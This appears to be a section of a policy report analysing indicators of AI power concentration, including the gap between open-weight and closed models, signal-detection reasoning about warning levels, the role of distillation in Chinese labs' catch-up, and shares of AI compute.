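The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar split between short and long tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

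These sources also disagree on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. Both could be right, because AISI tested only cyber skills.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with comparisons over many years. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time, but developers improve their models until the best all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Open-weight models then seem to have caught up, even if they are far behind on harder work. A new benchmark exaggerates the gap if it tests something that only the leading laboratory has learned to do.

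Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. They find that the gap moves in cycles, in which one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era and the others then work out how it did so. They also find that the time open-weight developers take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. Three eras provide only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend. This catch-up time can also shrink without open-weight models getting closer to the current frontier, because closed developers may have released several better models by the time an open-weight model matches the era's first closed one.

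The unit matters too. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete, collected by the testing organisation METR. The conversion from task length to months is

lag in months = log₂(closed task length / open task length) × months per doubling

Mozilla's figures are a ratio of 1.74 and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. That ratio is about 0.8 doublings, or a lag of 4.4 months. If closed models doubled their task length every 3.9 months instead, the same ratio would be a lag of only 3.1 months. So when progress speeds up, the difference in what the models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

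### Extending a trend

In June 2026, Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a half-joking forecast, *Prediction* (2026). It plots the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis measure. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

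The difference came largely from coding, where open-weight models had cut their lag from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. A drop of about 13 months on one benchmark lowers an average across 18 benchmarks by only 0.7 months, so small increases on the others can cancel it. Someone who saw only the headline index would have expected open models to catch up with closed ones by Christmas.

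Raschka's reading of 93 days is for 3 December 2026, the day Dborin's line reached zero. The reading uses the Progress Index, so it isn't a strict test of Dborin's line, which was fitted to the Intelligence Index. On the Intelligence Index, Mozilla found on 1 September that closed models held the first four places and the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader.

A straight-line trend in the gap also continues past zero. Extended for another year, Dborin's line would have put open-weight models well ahead of closed ones, which is hard to believe because their developers have mostly caught up by copying. Extrapolating Mozilla's figures can lead to the same mistake. In those figures, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open-weight models would draw level in about eleven months and then pull ahead. When the gap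 follows a sawtooth pattern, the slope of the line also depends on where the series begins and ends. A series that starts just before an open-weight release and ends just after one will show a shrinking gap even if the long-run average is constant.

### Hits, false alarms and warning levels

If someone wants a warning when the open-closed gap exceeds five months, whether they get one depends on which of these readings they use.

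| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index, 5% rule | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index, open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | Model of June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Model of June 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
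| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | Progress Index, day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index, a month later | 93 days |

Noise of this kind pulls likelihood ratios towards 1. Suppose the true gap has a 60% chance of exceeding five months if power is concentrating and a 20% chance if it is not, a ratio of 3. These figures are illustrative and ignore how the open-weight developers caught up, which can change what a small gap means. If a quarter of all readings fall on the wrong side of the five-month threshold, the probability of a reading above five months is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55 if power is concentrating and 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35 if it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.6.

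Early radar operators faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether a mark on the screen was an aircraft. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) recommends that intelligence agencies use signal detection theory, which grew out of that work. An alarm is a hit if the danger is real and a false alarm if it is not. A miss is a real danger that sets off no alarm. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. An alarm's likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

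The warning level determines both rates. In this illustrative example, readings of the gap average nine months if power is concentrating and five if it is not. In both cases, the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months.

| Warning level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 37% | 2.3 |
| 9 months | 50% | 9% | 5.5 |
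| 12 months | 16% | 1% | 16 |

A higher level makes each alarm more convincing but misses more real dangers. None of the three rows represents a better detector than the others. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible level is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and a better detector has a curve that lies further above the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the alarm is worthless. A common measure of the detector's quality is

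d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here d′ is 1.33 in every row, which is the difference between the two averages (four months) divided by the scatter (three months). The way to have more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to increase that ratio. If better measurement halved the scatter, a warning level of seven months would give 91% hits and 9% false alarms.

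The right warning level depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and people tend to change the level they use after a disaster. In McClelland's example, the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile in 1987, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year, in the same waters, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders more likely to make the second. People who watch AI developers could likewise lower their warning levels after a highly publicised surprise, and the resulting increase in alarms would not mean that the danger had increased.

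### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose, for illustration, that coups occur in 2% of country-years (one country observed for one year), and that a forecasting model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 country-years, 20 have coups, and the model flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 country-years without a coup, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15.5%, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same result: prior odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 are posterior odds of 9 to 49.

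McClelland gives a similar example with a better detector, a drug test with 95% hits and 5% false alarms at a company where 2% of employees use drugs. Only 28% of those who test positive are users. In such cases, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the base rate. With the coup model's 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, half of all alarms would be true if the base rate were 10%, but fewer than 2% would be if it were 0.2%. At a base rate of 2%, the model's false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.9% for most of its alarms to be true.

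An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. A warning from the coup model raises the probability of a coup from 2% to about 15%, which may justify a closer look at the country, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.2%. But observers who expect most alarms to be true will start to ignore them after the first few. They may also judge the model by how often it is right, which is the wrong measure because the model is right in 90% of country-years, while one that never gave a warning would be right in 98%.

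False alarms also accumulate over time and across indicators. An indicator with a 10% chance of a false alarm each year has a 65% chance of at least one within ten years, if the years are independent. Someone who watches twelve such indicators has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a single year, if the indicators are independent. Requiring two high readings in a row would remove many false alarms but would also delay real warnings.

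Forecasters of political upheaval can test their predictions against a long record of past cases. McClelland cites 2002 work by O'Brien that scored an algorithm for predicting instability in countries on its overall accuracy, recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of alarms that are true). There are no past cases of extreme AI power concentration, so nobody can calculate an indicator's hit rate.

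The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, since every crossing of a warning level in a year when power was not concentrating counts as a false alarm. But this still requires judging that power was not concentrating in those years, and a crossing caused by a slow process might only look like a false alarm at the time. The record is also short. Epoch's series for the open-closed gap begins in 2023, so by the end of 2026 it covers four years. An indicator with a 50% chance of a false alarm each year would still have about a 6% chance of producing none in four years.

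## Whether open-model catch-up shows diffusion or dependence on distillation

A small gap between open and closed models can have several causes. One possible cause is diffusion, where independent developers have learned to build frontier AI and no single company or government can keep it to itself. Another is dependence, where open-weight developers keep up by distilling closed models, whose owners could cut them off. Measuring the gap more precisely would not distinguish these causes, because it looks the same in both cases until someone restricts access.

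### Four explanations of a small gap

A developer with independent capability has enough chips, data and skilled researchers to train a strong model without the leaders' help. A developer can also pick up ideas from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, or from learning that something can be done. A developer that uses distillation learns from a leader's finished model as well as the leader's methods. Any or all of these can help explain why a rival has a strong model. The public can download that model only because the rival chose to release the weights, and the rival could withhold the weights of its next model.

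| Source of the rival's capability | If the leaders restrict access to their models | If the rival stops releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent capability | The gap stays small | The gap grows, but the rival still holds frontier AI |
| Copied ideas | The gap stays small unless the leaders also keep their methods secret | The gap grows, and the rival follows the leaders at a distance |
| Distillation | The gap grows as the leaders bring out new models | The gap grows, and the rival still needs its teachers |

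Independent capability is the best evidence for the dispersed scenario, because no leader can take it away. Reliance on distillation fits the company scenario much better, because a company that can slow its rivals by closing their accounts has a good deal of power over them, however small the gap in capability. Such reliance also fits the state scenario, since a government could order the company to close the accounts.

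If a rival stops releasing weights, the effect on how likely each scenario is depends on who made the decision. A developer that closes its models to make more money remains a competitor, and power could stay dispersed among several closed companies. If a government tells all its developers to stop publishing and give it their best models, the state scenario becomes more likely, even though the number of capable developers hasn't changed.

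### How distillation works and where it stops

The developer of the student model collects a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and records the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then adjusts the student's parameters to make those answers more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so training tries to minimise

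loss = − Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | prompt and answer so far)

where the sum runs over every token of every recorded answer. The loss is high wherever the student gives a low probability to what the teacher wrote next. Reasoning is more useful than a bare answer because it has many more tokens to learn from, and they show how to get to the answer.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured this by training copies of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three commercial models. They tested the copies on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

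| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the easier test, the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score from 3% to more than 50%, though some of that gain may come from learning to set out an answer in the expected form. On the harder test, reasoning added only one to five percentage points to the score the student achieved by learning from final answers. A student this small may lack the capacity for harder mathematics. Frontier developers train students hundreds of times larger, so we can infer little about them from the exact figures. But the experiment shows that the benefit of the same kind of teaching can vary greatly from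 one test to another.

Results for larger students show the same thing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, with four students that learned from it, all versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

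| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA, so MATH alone would overstate how far it has caught up. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, for example on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

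Imitation is also only one stage of training. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A student model can start this stage with skills copied from a teacher, but its developer still has to build the tasks and pay for the attempts.

### What distillation is worth

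Epoch AI begins by noting that in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai abroad) combined. Training efficiency gains that everyone shares leave that ratio unchanged, so to catch up, the poorer developers need an advantage that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

New ideas are unlikely to provide it. DeepSeek and others have invented important methods, but testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and the leaders have more. Copying ideas helps somewhat. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. But the leaders can copy too, and more easily when their rivals publish. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute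 on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to test what works.

Epoch AI considers distillation the most plausible way for these developers to keep up, and guesses that it could reduce the compute they need several-fold. It seemed to reduce the pre-training compute that the distilled Qwen models needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, but score only slightly lower on many tests. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it.

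We can roughly convert these factors into months. At the growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for frontier training compute, 4.5 times a year,

months = 12 × log(compute factor) / log(4.5)

A tenfold disadvantage is then equivalent to about 18 months. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, the remaining 2.5-fold disadvantage is equivalent to 7 months, and losing access to the teacher model would eventually add 11 months to the gap. If distillation cuts it by a factor of only 1.3, losing access would add about two months. Both savings are illustrative, and the conversion treats a difference in total compute spending as a difference in training compute. An 11-month change would be obvious, but a two-month change would be hard to distinguish from the gap's ordinary rise and fall between releases.

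### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using Claude models to train their own without permission. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, aimed at reasoning, grading other models' answers and politically sensitive questions. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, vision and the use of software tools. MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly for coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

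Anthropic also argued that these Chinese developers' models had improved quickly in significant part because they depended on American models. In its view, observers were therefore wrong to conclude from this progress that American export controls on advanced chips had failed. Anthropic regards distillation as another reason to keep the controls, because large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

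By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Between May and July, Alibaba accounted for over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 23 million. DeepSeek accounted for over 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

These counts are good evidence that developers wanted Claude's outputs, but they don't measure how much those outputs improved the student models. Measuring that would require comparing a student with an otherwise identical model trained without Claude's outputs. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these developers had collected. That finding is more relevant than the counts, but it doesn't show how much a developer that already had a strong model would have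 lost without distillation.

Chinese officials rejected the accusations, insisting in July that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law. Yet China's internet regulator began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent users' data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation is only slight evidence that the traffic was real, because a regulator might well look into such a public allegation even if it doubted it.

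### The case for a small role

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has trained open models, disputes how much distillation matters, though he doesn't deny that Chinese developers do it. In July he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that distillation contributed at most "to a relatively small degree" to Kimi K3, Moonshot's new flagship, and he credited the model's quality to good engineering. Moonshot reported that changes to the model's architecture and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. Chinese developers also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training, and catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method.

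*Open models recap*, by Lambert and Brand, argues that distillation has become less valuable because imitating a teacher model helps most in the supervised stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and that stage now matters less. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong closed model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that paying a frontier model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and probably too slow.

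Anthropic's February figures partly support Lambert. DeepSeek did use Claude for grading, but its 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. The summer figures fit the cost argument less well, since Alibaba's 151 million exchanges exceed the number of attempts in such a run. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) also describes a grey market where Chinese customers can buy access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. But Anthropic found that Alibaba mainly collected reasoning for supervised training, which is where Lambert expects distillation to help.

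Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, every developer could match Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, and none has. This shows that distillation is not sufficient, but not that Moonshot could have managed without it, which is what matters for judging whether the leaders could widen the gap. Lambert had addressed that question shortly before K3 came out, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), where he predicted that changes in access to distillation, for example through regulation, would not determine the balance between open and closed models. He thought money was more likely to.

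All of these parties have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models in question, competes with cheaper open ones and has long supported export controls. Moonshot's reputation depends on having built its own model, and Beijing wants its AI industry to look self-reliant. Lambert campaigns for open models and opposes restrictions on them, and Brand works for Prime Intellect, which develops tools for training them. Lambert nonetheless thinks Chinese developers use strong closed models for some of their training data and may gain a few months in particular areas, a view that is more credible because it goes against his interest. The two sides agree that distillation happens but disagree about how much it helps, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to settle that.

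### Kimi K3 and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and several public rankings placed it just behind the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* presented K3 as the end of America's commanding advantage, but mentioned distillation and smuggled chips as counterpoints. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 contradicted the view that Chinese laboratories were only distilling American models.

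On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The timing makes this a rough natural experiment, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew its two top models under a government order on 12 June, and restored them on 1 July. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also said that the officials had offered no evidence, and that copying a model's outputs is not theft because nobody holds copyright in them. The copyright argument has no bearing on where K3's abilities came from.

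Xian's joke is a good argument against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable 5. Even counting the three days in June, Moonshot could have used Fable for only about 18 days before the announcement, and a model of this size takes much longer to train from scratch. The joke is a weaker argument against Fable having helped at the end of training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges with Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would take roughly 500,000 exchanges, fewer than DeepSeek reportedly made in an average day of its July campaign. Fifteen days would be long enough to collect that much data and add a short round of training.

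The withdrawal is even weaker evidence about dependence on older teachers. It did not cover Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released on 28 May, or OpenAI's models. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to particular laboratories targeted its Opus models, although it also mentions one distillation case involving a model in the class of Fable or the stronger Mythos. Moonshot could also have kept training on answers it had already saved. It is also unclear whether Fable would have been much more useful than older teachers. Lambert says that researchers who tried stronger teachers for supervised training have often found no improvement over older ones. If he is right, losing the newest teacher for 19 days would hardly have affected K3, even if K3 depended heavily on distillation in general.

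Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probabilities are 50% that K3's quality was mostly independent of distillation, 40% that it depended on older teachers, and 10% that it depended on Fable. Suppose also that the probability of a strong K3 in mid-July was 90%, 80% and 20% under these explanations, respectively. The posterior probabilities are then about 57%, 41% and 3%. The timing nearly rules out dependence on Fable but leaves the ratio of independence to dependence on older teachers almost unchanged.

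Moonshot's next release provides slightly more evidence. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by one month less at its November release than K3 had at its own. Anthropic had closed many of the accounts by then, so the lag might have grown if distillation accounted for most of the catch-up. But new accounts can replace closed ones, and the timing of releases could easily explain a one-month difference.

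The leaders' release decisions could also explain why K3 came so close. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they were unsure what the government would let them release.

### Openness that a developer can reverse

A developer that can build strong models independently keeps the open-closed gap small only if it publishes the weights. Companies have changed their minds about publishing weights several times. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were the way forward for Meta. The company later moved towards closed models, but has since offered an open one again, Muse Spark Open. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought Alibaba was becoming more closed. Three months later, Alibaba announced that it would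 release the weights of Qwen 3.8, although it had usually kept its largest models closed.

Lambert thinks Chinese developers first released their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. These reasons could disappear once a developer has enough customers, or once its investors want more revenue. Lambert expects funding problems to reach Chinese open-weight developers first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and to affect their models three to nine months later.

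Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July. This makes a sudden closure less likely in the near future, but it also suggests that openness depends partly on the Chinese government. If the government came to regard a model as dangerous or strategically valuable, it could presumably reverse the policy for every Chinese developer at once. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the gap would then grow for a reason unrelated to technical ability.

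A developer can also restrict openness gradually through licences. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence, but its successor, GLM-5.3, requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion. A capability index would not detect these changes.

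If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the existing ones would remain available but become outdated. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued, the leaders' advantage in task length over those open models would grow eightfold within a year.

### A worked example in two steps

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone gives AI power concentration a 20% chance and then learns that the open-closed gap is small. They think a small gap has a probability of 0.8 if power stays dispersed and 0.5 if it concentrates. The second figure is fairly high because a small gap could depend on distillation, or on a policy of openness that will not last. The odds of concentration fall from 0.25 to

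0.25 × (0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 0.156

which is a probability of about 13.5%. A small gap is therefore reassuring, but only mildly.

Now suppose the leaders cut off their rivals' access to teacher models. A gap that was small beforehand has a 0.6 chance of staying small if power will remain dispersed, and a 0.15 chance if power will concentrate.

| Observation after the cut | Probability if dispersed | Probability if concentrating | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concentration |
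|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays small | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 4% |
| The gap widens | 0.4 | 0.85 | 2.1 | About 25% |

If the gap widens, the final probability is higher than the original 20%, because the small gap turned out to depend on something the leaders controlled. The second observation also changes the probability much more than the first, so someone who wants to know whether power is concentrating would learn more from what happens after a cut than from a more precise measurement of the gap before it.

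The 4% figure combines two different risks. Suppose the original 20% consisted of 10% for the company scenario and 10% for the state scenario. Suppose also that the chance of the gap staying small after a cut was 0.05 in the company scenario and 0.25 in the state scenario, which still averages 0.15. If the gap then stayed small, the company scenario would fall to 0.6% and the state scenario only to about 3%. An independent Chinese developer makes it hard for an American company to dominate, but does much less to stop a government from taking control of the developers in its own country.

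The example also assumes that distillation can be cut off. Uren doubts that anything short of a complete ban would keep Chinese developers away from American models, because the grey market that supplies them has many other paying customers. Technical defences are also imperfect. Allouah and colleagues tested one that alters a teacher model's outputs to make them less useful for training. It reduced a student model's score on GSM8K from 57% to 34%, but a student that gave more weight to the most useful outputs still reached 52%.

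Suppose there were a 50% chance that a supposed cut in rivals' access to the models they distill from made no real difference, and that a small gap would then have a 0.8 chance of staying small in every scenario. The likelihoods would become 0.7 and 0.475. A gap that stayed small would lower the probability of concentration only to about 10%, and one that widened would raise it to about 21%. An observer would need evidence that rivals had really lost access to those models before reading much into a stable gap.

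The decision to cut access may also be evidence of concentration. If leaders were 1.5 times as likely to cut access when power is concentrating than when it is not, the original results of 4% and 25% would rise to about 6% and 33%.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Nobody has yet cut off access to teacher models for long enough to test clearly whether open models depend on distillation to catch up. Until someone does, other observations can help show why a gap between open and closed models is small.

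| Companion observation | More likely with independent capability | More likely with dependence on a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's training compute | Close to the leaders' | Far too low to explain its scores |
| First-to-market methods | The rival introduces methods that the leaders then adopt | The rival's methods always appear after the leaders' |
| New private tests | Its rank is about the same as on public tests | It falls well behind, especially on subjects it had no reason to copy |
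| Timing of new skills | They don't follow any one closed model's release | They appear soon after a closed model shows them |
| Training records | An auditor can trace the data and finds few teacher outputs | Teacher outputs make up much of the data for important skills |

Compute is probably the most useful of these, because a rival with as many chips as the leaders has less need to distil their models. Brand and Lambert believe that Chinese developers' chip supply grew substantially in late 2025 and early 2026 through smuggling, data centres abroad and domestic production. That would help explain K3's ability without distillation. But if Anthropic is right that distillation at scale also needs advanced chips, a larger supply is evidence for both explanations. It would be more informative to compare the compute used for a particular model with that used for closed models of similar ability,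 but developers rarely publish these figures.

New methods are evidence of research skill. K3 uses an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) that Moonshot introduced in an earlier model, building on academic work from 2024. A company that only copied finished models would have had little reason to develop it. But a company can invent a better architecture and still rely on another developer's model for training data, so the mechanism is stronger evidence that Moonshot could learn to manage without distillation than that it already does.

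Private tests have a different weakness, which is that a poor result can have causes other than distillation. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, early results put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A distilled model might show this pattern, but so might an independently trained one whose developer had concentrated on well-known tests. The result is therefore good evidence that K3's published scores overstate its general ability, but much weaker evidence about where that ability came from. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to compare K3's performance on skills that Moonshot is known to have sought from Claude, such as coding and tool use, with its performance on skills that Moonshot did not seek from Claude but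 that feature equally in well-known tests.

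## What other candidate indicators can and cannot tell apart

Like the open-closed gap, most other candidate indicators have readings that fit more than one explanation, including compute shares, AI's share of AI research, unreleased models, government control over releases, and market shares. To judge any of these, an observer needs the latest reading, how likely that reading is under each scenario, the strongest innocent explanation for it, and a companion observation that could test that explanation. All the scenario probabilities below are illustrative.

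### Shares of AI compute

A company or country with most of the world's AI chips could train the strongest models and deny others the means to compete. Measured concentration depends on whether one counts the chips' owners or their users. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

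The laboratories that build frontier models use much less than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
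| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. The share this represents depends on how many of the world's chips are assumed to have been running at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The five laboratories' share is therefore 31% of the chips sold, and either 38% or 51% of those running, depending on the installation time.

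Some of the estimates also rest on weak evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which its rival OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's data-centre capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the memo may be wrong.

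The difference between who owns compute and who uses it can be interpreted in two opposite ways. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, some of it from competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. This could be a sign of dispersion, since two companies that own hardly any chips reached the frontier and the owners preferred collecting rent to keeping rivals out. But it could equally be a sign of dependence, because an owner that changed its mind could end a rival's research. The contracts would help to distinguish between these interpretations, especially their length and the owner's grounds for cancelling.

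The 71% figure has an innocent explanation. Data centres cost so much that only very large companies can build many of them. An ownership share this high might have a probability of 0.7 in the dispersed scenario, 0.85 in the company scenario and 0.8 in the state scenario. Relative to the dispersed scenario, the likelihood ratios would then be only about 1.2 for the company scenario and 1.1 for the state scenario.

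It would be more diagnostic if one or two developers used a large share of the world's compute. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If that outcome had a 5% chance in the dispersed scenario and a 30% chance in the company scenario, its ratio would be 6. The two companies' compute now seems to be growing about as fast as the illustration assumes, or faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. AI chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power is probably growing roughly fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI.

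Counts by country vary even more with the method. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but that figure omits smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 6% and 12%. A separate estimate based on customs records puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Counting chips instead of computing power raises China's share to about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker.

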